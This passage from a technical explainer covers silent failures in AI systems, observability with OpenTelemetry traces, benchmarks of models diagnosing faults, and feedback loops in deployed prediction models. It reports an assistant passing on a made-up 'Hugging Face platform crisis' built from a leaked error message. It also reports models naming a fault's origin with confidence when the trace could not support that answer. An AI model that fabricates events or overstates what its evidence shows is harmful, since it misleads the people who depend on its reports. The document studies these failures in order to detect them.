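| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1 | A monitoring script stopped at a malformed character and stayed down for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | 67 automatic checks ran empty code for months and always passed |
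| Fabrication | 4 | A daily digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days while macOS blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal |

Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous class of failure and specific to systems built on language models. In one case, a malformed character cut a request short, and a server replied with error 400. A script wrote the error message to the same channel as its data, so the message ended up in the notes that another language model was supposed to summarise. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its owner as a routine digest. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had no such crisis. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel.

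The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, but a person looking at its output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The owner would notice that a digest seemed shallow, for example, or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu also found that the automatic checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of the first 15 incidents, though two might have triggered a partial warning. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

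The comparison with unit tests is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the study includes only faults that got past them. If the tests had caught 980 of 1,000 faults before release, the study would include only some of the other 20, and the tests' share of discoveries would still be zero. The 70% shows how people found the faults that the tests missed, and it may be unusually high because this owner set aside half an hour every week just to look at the product.

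There is also reason for caution because nobody independently checked how Wu and Claude classified the incidents. Claude had helped build the system and also drafted the paper. The study covers one system for eight weeks and leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the end.

### Why the tests missed them, and how many remain

Most of these faults depended on a combination of conditions that the tests did not include. Removing a workaround exposed a bug in a different part of Claude's software, and the reasoning bug occurred only in idle sessions. In another of Wu's cases, the assistant saved notes in a file whose name happened to control the messaging system. The owner received no replies for the next 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

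The test environment often differed from the real one too. Many Anthropic employees used a different build of Claude Code than the public did, and Wu's development computer ran Linux while the live system ran on a Mac. Testing the exact public version and releasing changes gradually would help, but neither guarantees that the tests will include the combination of conditions that triggers a failure.

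People noticed many of these failures because they were reading the output. In an automated workflow, a bad result may pass through several more steps before anyone sees it. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) said that quality drops in such workflows go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

We know about these incidents because somebody noticed them and the operators published an account, so we can't use them to estimate how common silent failures are. The Microsoft study by Chen, Yan and colleagues has a broader sample, covering incidents in generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the high-severity cases it analysed, the service returned invalid output without an error. People reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. But the figures are old, nearly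 half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the data include only failures that a person or monitor detected.

To estimate the real rate, an operator would have to check a random sample of the outputs that the software recorded as successes, as the bank does with its weekly phone calls.

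## Observability: what to record beyond errors

Operators use monitoring to answer questions they chose in advance, such as how many requests failed in the past hour. Observability is how well they can work out from the recorded data what the system did and why, even when they didn't anticipate the question. When Claude Code became forgetful in spring 2026, it would have helped to compare sessions that had been idle for over an hour with the rest. Hardly anyone would have put that comparison on a dashboard beforehand, and engineers can make it afterwards only if their records link every reply to its session and show when each message arrived.

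### Metrics, logs and traces

*Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) applies three standard types of record to language models. A *metric* is a number the software measures repeatedly, such as the average response time per minute. Metrics take little storage because one number can cover thousands of requests, but they contain little information about any single request. A *log* is a list of dated entries, each describing one event, such as a server loading a new model. A *trace* links all the steps the system took to handle one request. Each step is a *span*, with a start time, a duration and further details.

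One request may pass through several programs, so each program hands the next an identifier for the trace. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) explains that tracing depends on this handover. If one program drops the identifier, the trace no longer connects the later steps to the earlier ones.

Engineers usually need metrics, traces and logs. A metric may show that replies slowed down at two o'clock. Traces from that hour can then show which step became slow, and the log of the server that ran that step may show why.

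### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks the coding assistant to fix a failing test for a date function. The assistant calls its model, reads a file, looks up its saved notes on the project and calls the model again.

| Step | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | The programmer gets a patch | Session, versions of the assistant and the code, total time and cost |
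| First model call | The model asks for the file with the date function | Model requested, model that answered, prompt version, settings, input, output, tokens, time |
| Tool call | The assistant reads the file | Tool name and version, arguments, result, time |
| Memory read | The assistant finds a note that the project uses a certain date library | Search query, notes found, when each was written |
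| Second model call | The model writes a patch for that library | The same as for the first model call |

The patch is wrong because the project switched to another library in the spring and nobody updated the note. Every step succeeded, so the error log is empty. The full trace contains the outdated note, its date and the model input that included it, which is enough to find the cause. A trace without this content would show only four successful steps of normal length.

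Recording versions helps an engineer find what changed between a good week and a bad one. The trace should include both the model name the developer requested and the one the supplier reported, because a general name can point to different models over time. Token counts let the operator calculate the cost. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 7.5 cents. A separate count of the input tokens that the supplier had already processed and saved is also useful. A sudden drop in that count might have pointed to the Claude Code bug that stopped servers from reusing their saved copies.

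VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar trace for Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's editor. The trace records both model names, the token counts, the time until the first piece of the reply arrives and the exact version of the programmer's code.

A fraud detector needs a shorter record: the features as the model received them, the model version, the score, the threshold and the decision, with the true label added later. Recomputing the features later from the payments database is risky because a feature such as "purchases in the last 24 hours" may change once late transactions arrive, and the engineer would then be examining an input the model never had.

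### A shared vocabulary, still unfinished

Programs from different suppliers can contribute to one trace only if they use compatible formats. OpenTelemetry is an open, vendor-neutral standard for producing and transmitting metrics, logs and traces, and its conventions for generative AI define common field names. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of every model call to include the operation and the provider, and the record of a failed call to include the error type. It recommends recording token counts, the model that answered and the reason generation stopped. Prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results are optional. The April 2026 version has no field for the prompt version on a model call, so an operator has to add one.

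The conventions still have "Development" status, so the names can change. The project has moved them to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there by 21 August. The newer text also covers planning and memory operations and defines a standard way to attach a grade to an output, although a separate program has to do the grading.

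Developers are using the conventions anyway. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code among the assistants that can export data through OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, traces from Claude Code are still in beta.

Many tools deviate from the standard. In a talk called *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked 13 toolkits by how well they follow it. Some replace the standard names with their own, and one uses the right names but stores numbers as text. If a toolkit records token use under one name and the dashboard searches for another, the dashboard displays zero and reports no error, which an operator could easily mistake for low usage. Groves calls the ranking personal, but it is sound advice to send a test request and inspect the raw record before relying on any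 claim of compatibility.

Operators can also turn off content recording by mistake. In some Copilot sessions, setting the variable that controls it to "true" turns it off, because the variable accepts only four named modes.

Even when companies use identical field names, each records only its own part of the work. Many companies send their model calls through a gateway, a server that can log them all. But as Wang points out, a gateway has no record of files that an assistant opens on a programmer's computer. A customer's trace also can't follow a request inside the supplier's data centre. During the routing fault of August 2025, such a trace would probably have shown an ordinary, successful call to Claude Sonnet 4.

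### The cost of keeping content

Most real traces would not include the outdated note in the example. OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and replies by default because of storage costs, legal requirements and the need to control who can read users' data. Copilot and Claude Code leave content out unless someone turns on content recording.

Recording full content takes a lot of storage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, collected traces from multi-agent systems. The median trace contained about 108,000 tokens and the largest about 638,000. At four bytes per token, 100,000 median traces a day would fill about 43 gigabytes, or 16 terabytes a year. Analysing them costs more than storing them. Zhang and colleagues paid $16.45 to have DeepSeek-v4-pro read 275 full traces, or about 6 cents each, so reading 100,000 a day would cost about $6,000 daily.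 Condensing the traces to one line per step cut the bill for all 275 to $1.91, with similar accuracy. A simple coding request would usually cost less than these multi-agent runs.

Many operators therefore keep only a sample of requests. A good plan is to store everything for a few days, then keep the requests that users complained about and a random sample of the rest. This is better than keeping just the requests that raised an error, which would save the most space but discard every silent failure.

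Privacy is the harder problem because a coding assistant's prompts can contain unpublished source code, customer records and passwords that a programmer pasted by mistake. Copying them all into one log lets an intruder find them in one place and lets the operator's own staff read them. A trace can still identify its source when the content is left out. Once an operator turns on export, Copilot's traces can include the code repository's address, its branch and the organisation that owns it.

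For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the trace. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can record a short preview and a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. Identical prompts have identical hashes, so an engineer can tell when a prompt changed without reading it. But the hash doesn't show how much the prompt changed, because even a different comma produces a completely different hash. An outsider can also identify a short, predictable text by hashing guesses until one matches.

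Deleting records early also limits the harm from a leak. But a security hole in the assistant's code may go unnoticed for three months, and operators who delete traces after 30 days won't have them to help explain it. Some laws also require operators to keep certain logs.

### Other sources of evidence

A trace shows how the system produced an output, but usually not whether the output was any good. Operators can draw on several other sources:

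| Source | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data validation at the input | Missing fields, wrong formats, impossible values | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Fixed test prompts on the live system | Changes in the system itself | Changes in what users ask |
| Sampled outputs graded by people | Wrong answers that the software logged as successes | Rare errors, and flaws the grader overlooks |
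| Sampled outputs graded by a judge model | Common errors, in large volumes | Errors the judge would make too |
| User feedback | Failures that annoy people | Failures that people don't notice |
| Aggregate usage analysis | New uses and patterns across many conversations | Whether a particular answer was right |

*Data validation* applies fixed rules to each input or batch before the model uses it. A rule that the median payment must lie between €10 and €100 would catch the switch from euros to cents on the first day. Catching a feed that got stuck and kept delivering yesterday's payments would require a separate rule about dates. For the coding assistant, a rule could reject any tool result that contains an error message instead of data. That would have stopped the false report of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".

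*Fixed test prompts* are requests that the operator sends to the live system on a schedule, ideally by the same route as users' requests. Because the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the results suggests that the system has changed, not its users. Easy prompts are best for finding rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server and fail, and the operator sends 200 prompts, there is an 80% chance that at least one reaches that server (1 − 0.992^200). If the system normally fails 40 of the 200, nobody will notice one more failure, but if it normally passes them all, a single failure is a reason to investigate. Harder prompts are still necessary to detect a small loss of ability. No set of single requests would have revealed the idle-session bug in Claude Code.

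*Judge models*, even fairly good ones, give a distorted picture when errors are rare. Suppose 3% of 10,000 patches are bad, and the judge catches two thirds of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. It then flags 200 bad patches and 485 good ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are right, and the share of patches it flags, 6.9%, is more than double the true error rate. If the share of bad patches doubles to 6%, the flagged share rises only to 8.7%. A few human grades can correct the average, as described earlier, but they don't show which of the flags no human has checked are wrong.

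Judges also have biases: they tend to favour long answers and answers written in their own style, and the order of two answers can affect which one they prefer. Running each comparison in both orders helps with the last problem. Replacing the judge with a newer model can shift all the scores even when the product hasn't changed, so the operator should keep a fixed set of old outputs and have each new judge grade them.

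*User feedback* can be explicit or implicit. Copilot collects explicit feedback by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but the people who vote may be unusually pleased or unusually angry. It also counts how often programmers accept or reject an edit, and measures how much of the accepted code is still there later. This implicit feedback includes people who never vote, but it is ambiguous. Programmers may keep insecure code for years because nobody has noticed the security hole, or delete good code the next day because the customer wanted something else.

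*Aggregate usage analysis* looks for patterns in usage without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, does this for Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few users and checks the descriptions again for private information, so analysts see only the groups that remain. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

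For the coding assistant, a tool like Clio might show that many users had started asking for help with a programming language the developer had never tested. It is much less useful for finding rare failures, because the rule that protects individuals also removes small groups. The summaries can also contain mistakes, which an analyst who is not allowed to open the conversations will struggle to notice.

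### Whether a trace is enough to find the cause

Two studies from August 2026 tested whether language models could diagnose faults from traces. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) used simulated workflows in which agents had to update one record, such as an order or a support ticket. In 216 of the 312 traces, one of nine components chose a reference to the wrong record. The reference was valid, so the workflow continued normally for several steps, updated the wrong record and failed a final check. The study tested whether five models could detect that something had gone wrong and identify the step where the fault began.

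With the full trace, the models detected nearly every failure, and four of the five usually found its origin. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that map directly to generic OpenTelemetry fields. The models still detected failures with an F1 score of at least 99.5%, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. In 99% of their answers, they identified the origin as the step that updated the wrong record, where the damage became visible.

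The missing information was mainly each component's decision about which reference to use. Removing that alone reduced every model's accuracy to zero. This is partly due to the design. Zhu and Pu created the faults in pairs, and without the decisions the two traces in a pair were identical, so a reader who gave both the same answer could be right at most half the time. Removing the records that link references to actual objects also lowered accuracy, to between 9% and 66%. Removing the inputs and results of tools did not lower accuracy for four of the models. For this kind of fault, details of later steps could even distract the models from the origin.

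These findings are evidence against the usual default of leaving content out. They are less clearly evidence against OpenTelemetry itself, because the standard has optional fields for messages and tool arguments, and an operator who used them might well record the decisive choice.

Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models would acknowledge that a trace was not enough to identify its origin. They used pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, so naming a single origin was always unjustified. The last column shows the results when they told the models to rule out the alternatives before answering.

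| Model | Origin found with the full trace | Unjustified answers | Unjustified answers after ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

When an engineer asks a model to explain an incident, the model may give a confident answer that the records cannot support. Even a model that is good at finding causes may do this often.

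The high scores with full traces probably overstate the models' ability, because nearly all the faults followed one simple pattern. On 218 traces of natural failures from three public agent systems, the same models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases when the content was included, and in none when it was left out. Zhu and Pu had shortened long requests in these traces, which may have made the task harder.

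Zhang and colleagues studied faults in the agents' surroundings by running five applications, including a database assistant and a book-writing system, and inserting ten types of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted results and messages sent to the wrong agent. The faulty and normal runs produced 275 traces. The best of five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right type of fault in 24.8% of faulty cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%.

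These traces contained content, so missing text was not the only difficulty. The table shows how often the right fault was among DeepSeek's top three guesses, for some of the types:

| Fault | Cases out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Message to another agent times out | 23 |
| Tool is about 15 seconds slow | 11 |
| Tool result is corrupted | 4 |
| Same tool call repeats in a loop | 2 |
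| Guardrail lets through a forbidden request | 1 |
| Oversized result floods the model's input | 0 |

The model was good at spotting the two faults that an ordinary error log would also record. Its failure on loops is surprising, because the condensed trace included the number of times each call had repeated. A simple rule that flags three identical calls would find most loops, though Zhang and colleagues did not test such rules. Operators should probably use plain counts and time limits for these faults and save the language model for questions that need interpretation.

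Other faults, such as an oversized result, are hard to recognize from the trace alone because the reader doesn't know what is normal. When Zhang and colleagues added a trace of a normal run with the same input, the share of oversized results that a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, included in its top three rose by 55 percentage points. It therefore helps to keep traces of the fixed test prompts from when the system worked well. A normal run did not help with the guardrail, the check that should block forbidden requests, because the trace records "pass" whether the guardrail approved a harmless request or wrongly let a forbidden one through. The reader also needs to know the policy to tell the two apart.

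Stronger models might do better on these traces, since DeepSeek was the only large model tested and came fourth of five in Zhu and Pu's test. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the run, DeepSeek's first guess changed in 48% of cases, though its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Traces of individual requests are even less informative about the machines that run a model. A server processes many requests in one batch, so a fault in a graphics chip is not specific to any one request. Scheinert and colleagues deliberately caused four kinds of fault on a cluster of eight such machines and tested 24 automatic methods of finding the source. The two methods that relied on traces largely failed, and the 20 that relied on metrics worked for only some faults. The two that combined several types of record were the most accurate.

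## Feedback loops between a model and the data it learns from

A trace ends when the system delivers its output, but the output can still affect the world. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that operators later use to judge or retrain it. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because of a risk score, which changes the outcome in the records, or a bank may refuse a loan, which leaves no repayment outcome to record.

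A feedback loop causes drift in the formal sense, because P(X,Y) changes, but the model causes the change. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes drift with an outside cause. The first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts in hospitals, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. But if doctors prevent sepsis because of the alerts, the records change only because the model is in use. Drift tests cannot distinguish the two cases. Retraining on recent data is a sensible response to outside drift, but in a loop the model has already influenced those data.

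A model can affect its data in three ways:

- *Through people's behaviour.* A forecast that oil will become more expensive makes traders buy now, which raises the price.
- *Through what gets recorded.* A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan.
- *Through other models.* One system changes the world, and another system learns from the result.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) distinguishes direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. If the review system improves, people click on different products, and the product system learns from those clicks. The two systems can belong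 to different companies, as when two investment firms' models trade in the same market. Each firm's logs then contain only half of the loop. Loops are also harder to notice when they develop slowly, for instance because the operator seldom updates the model.

### A good model that appears to fail

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 60 of the 100 flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 60.

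| | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of all deteriorations that the model flagged | 75% | 60% |

The model is as good as before and 30 people have avoided harm, yet precision has halved. An operator who mistakes this drop for degradation might switch off a model that works.

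Retraining can do more damage. In the new records, patients of this kind deteriorate only 30% of the time, so a retrained model estimates their risk at 30%. If doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 40%, they stop treating this group, and the rate of deterioration returns to 60%. The next retraining restores the 60% score, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats. No single score can be right, because any score above 40% leads to a true rate of 30%, and any score below it leads to a true rate of 60%. Mixing old and new records would make the swings smaller, but the score would still not match the rate for either treated or untreated patients.

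In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treatment affects a published model's apparent accuracy. They added treatments to real hospital records for some of the flagged patients, then changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model had not changed. In further simulations where the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of deteriorations caught was off by about 40% of its true value, and precision by about 65%.

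Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes that treatment has altered. But if doctors treat every flagged patient, none are left for measuring precision. If they leave ten flagged patients untreated because those ten look well, the ten are not typical. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that excluding treated patients can cause extra false alarms. Its simulations also explore how too much trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has got worse.

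### A harmful model that appears to work

Loops can also make a bad policy look accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several such deaths, a retrained model puts the chance at 0%. If the technology has improved in the meantime, the hospital's records will not show that these patients could now benefit.

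van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a similar case in cancer care. A clinic used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, and now gives it only to patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

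Suppose each group has 100 patients. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

Someone monitoring a model therefore cannot interpret a change in AUC without knowing how treatment changed. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat high-risk patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a fall in AUC means the model has helped. They also prove that a model with accurate probabilities both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment, because it has not changed any outcomes. Both results assume a single yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals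 are more complicated, so the direction of the AUC alone would be weak evidence of whether a model had helped.

### What happened to simulated hospital models

The broadest test of such loops in medicine is *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, a 2023 simulation study by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues. They used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston, to simulate doctors acting on models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. They varied how often the doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked.

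They compared the models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so each model had to catch 90% of the cases it was meant to detect. Specificity is the share of patients who are not cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | Model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
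| Hospital uses a kidney model, then trains a new mortality model | Mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second and third scenarios are hidden loops. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the kidney model changes the records the mortality model learns from. When both models run at once, a treatment prompted by one can make the other's prediction out of date within hours. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* points out that new predictions would then need fresh data, which can be expensive or impractical to gather.

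Vaid and colleagues conclude that no method of updating models seems to work in every setting. The wide ranges reflect their assumptions about doctors and treatments, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation shows that ordinary retraining can make a model worse under plausible conditions, but it does not measure how often this happens in real hospitals.

### Outcomes that never enter the records

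A model can distort its data without changing anyone's behaviour. Statisticians call the problem *selective labels* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. The declined card payments described earlier are one example. Another is bail, because a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if a judge releases them.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the lending platform LendingClub from 2012. The platform issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Among all applicants, the default rate could be anywhere from 2%, if everyone rejected would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. The platform lent to none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660. Giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants can't show how often those applicants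 would have defaulted, because the data include no borrowers with such low scores.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a lender's tests overestimate its model's performance because they cover only accepted applicants, whom the model considered least risky. They had a rare chance to check this because one lender had approved some loans at random. Adding guessed outcomes for rejected applicants to the training data brought only modest gains, and correcting the evaluation was more useful. Their evaluation method repeatedly fills in plausible outcomes for the rejected applicants, and they estimate that using it to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profits by about 8%.

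Repeated retraining can make an initial mistake permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which all loan applicants would repay, with 90% of them in group A and the rest in group B. The model is so simple that it can raise B's score only by lowering A's. With complete data, training would set both scores equal and the lender would accept everyone. But if the model starts with even a slight preference for B, the lender accepts only B. Every borrower repays, and retraining pushes the preference to its maximum. Because the lender sees repayment data only for applicants it accepts, it never finds out that the 90% it rejects would also have repaid.

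Police records have a related problem because officers find crime where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two districts and one officer. An urn contains a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which district the officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes the officer more likely to return to that district and record more crime.

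If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in a second, the second eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the final split is random and depends on the starting records. The first result holds only over an infinitely long run. From an even start, the records would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before the second district got 90% of patrols. The loop concentrates patrols much faster when old records expire, as they do in real systems that train only on recent data.

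Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols using estimated drug-crime rates from Oakland and let old records expire. In a simulation of the two districts with the most recorded crime, the top district should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

The proposed remedy is to discard more of the records from places that officers visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts, the police remove from the data 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, patrols then settled near the right proportions. The correction also worked on the inputs to PredPol, a commercial prediction program, though the results remained noisy. The correction depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search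 more aggressively in one district, the corrected data will still be biased.

### Does repeated retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The data distribution, which ordinary theory treats as fixed, therefore becomes D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. In each round of retraining, the operator uses model θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ) and picks as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest average loss on those data.

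Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

- ε limits how far the distribution can move when the model changes by one unit
- β limits how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the data or the model
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best model

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single model if ε < γ/β. Each retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is at or above the limit, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining can fail to converge. In the hospital example, a tiny change in a score near 40% switches treatment on or off, so no finite ε exists and the theorem does not apply.

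For example, suppose prices would rise by 1% on average without a forecast, and each percentage point of forecast rise adds another ε points because people buy early. A forecast of θ then leads to an average rise of 1 + εθ. If the loss is squared error, the best new forecast is the average of the latest data, so θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ. Both β and γ equal 2, so the limit for ε is 1.

| Retraining | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 |
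|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 7.44 |

With ε = 0.5, the forecast approaches 2, and a forecast of 2 produces an average rise of 2. With ε = 1.2, each correction raises prices by more than it raises the forecast, so the forecast grows without limit.

Operators rarely know ε, but they can check whether successive retrained models differ less and less. This check is rough because the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution, while in practice outside drift also changes the data. The theory also assumes that the operator sees every outcome, which selective labels prevent.

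### A stable model may not be a good one

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it produces itself. The price forecast of 2 is both stable and optimal, but in other cases the stable model and the optimal model can differ.

In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model gives people in one group a probability of 0.5 + θ for some event, and the event then happens with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. A second group mirrors the first. Retraining leads to θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75%, the event happens 75% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 0.33 the error is slightly lower, about 0.183, even though the model predicts 83% and the event happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated prediction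 lowers the error because it makes people's outcomes more uniform and easier to predict.

If ε is small, the stable and optimal models must be close together. If ε is larger, they can be far apart even when retraining converges. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where the only stable model is the worst possible one, with the highest loss on the data it produces.

Even a model that is optimal in this sense only minimises prediction error. The radiotherapy model became more accurate because its use contributed to the deaths it predicted, so an operator who cares about survival has to measure it separately from accuracy.

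### Breaking the loop, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is a *held-out group*. The hospital withholds the alert for a random 10% of the patients the model would flag. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 would get no alert, and about 60 of those would deteriorate if none were treated for other reasons. The hospital could then estimate the model's true precision to within about 10 percentage points, but about 30 of those 60 patients would have been fine with the alert. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify ethically once the model is part of standard care.

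Researchers can randomise whole wards or hospitals instead of individual patients, then compare how their patients fare. This tests the more important question of whether using the model helps people. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can be expensive and take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

*Randomised actions* work better where mistakes do little harm. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, and a bank can let through a few small payments that its fraud detector would decline. If the lender approves one in 50, each of these loans counts 50 times in the evaluation. The lender pays for this information through extra defaults. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies a related idea to recruitment, where a firm learns the quality only of the people it interviews.

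Randomisation can also reveal whether a loop exists before anyone builds a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and testing whether the outcomes differ. By their formula, detecting a difference between 60% and 30% takes about 22 people per group, while a difference between 60% and 55% takes about 750. But tests of these sizes would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many people. In a hospital, the method would mean giving doctors random predictions about real patients, which would usually be unacceptable.

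*Recording the action taken* is easier. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking which patients a prediction affected, so that later developers can separate or exclude their data. The record should include the score, whether a doctor saw it and what treatment followed. But simply adding treatment as another model input can make things worse, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients and the model may learn that treatment itself is a sign of danger.

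*Causal estimates* use such records to work out what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues' correction for precision is:

true precision = observed precision − (model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the hospital example, the model flags 10% of patients and prevents 30 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, an effect of −3 percentage points. The correction gives the right precision, 30% + 3%/0.10 = 60%.

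The calculation needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, ideally from a randomised trial. If the hospital thinks that treatment saves a third of these patients when it saves half, it will estimate a precision of 45% and may wrongly conclude that the model has degraded. The correction worked well in Ansari and colleagues' simulations, but it handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

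For lenders that approve no one at random, Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range of repayment rates for rejected applicants and training against the worst case in that range. In simulated lending, this worked almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. A narrower range gives a better guarantee, so the lender still needs some outside knowledge about the applicants it rejects. A lender that can afford the losses is probably better off approving a few applicants at random, because their outcomes also show when that knowledge has gone out of date.

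## Closed-loop optimisation: how it works and how it goes wrong

In closed-loop optimisation, a system collects data from its own use, finds changes that would improve its score on some signal in those data, and applies them to its own parameters or settings without a person approving each one. In most of the loops described so far, a person decides when to retrain the model and whether to release the new version.

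### What may change, and what runs without a person

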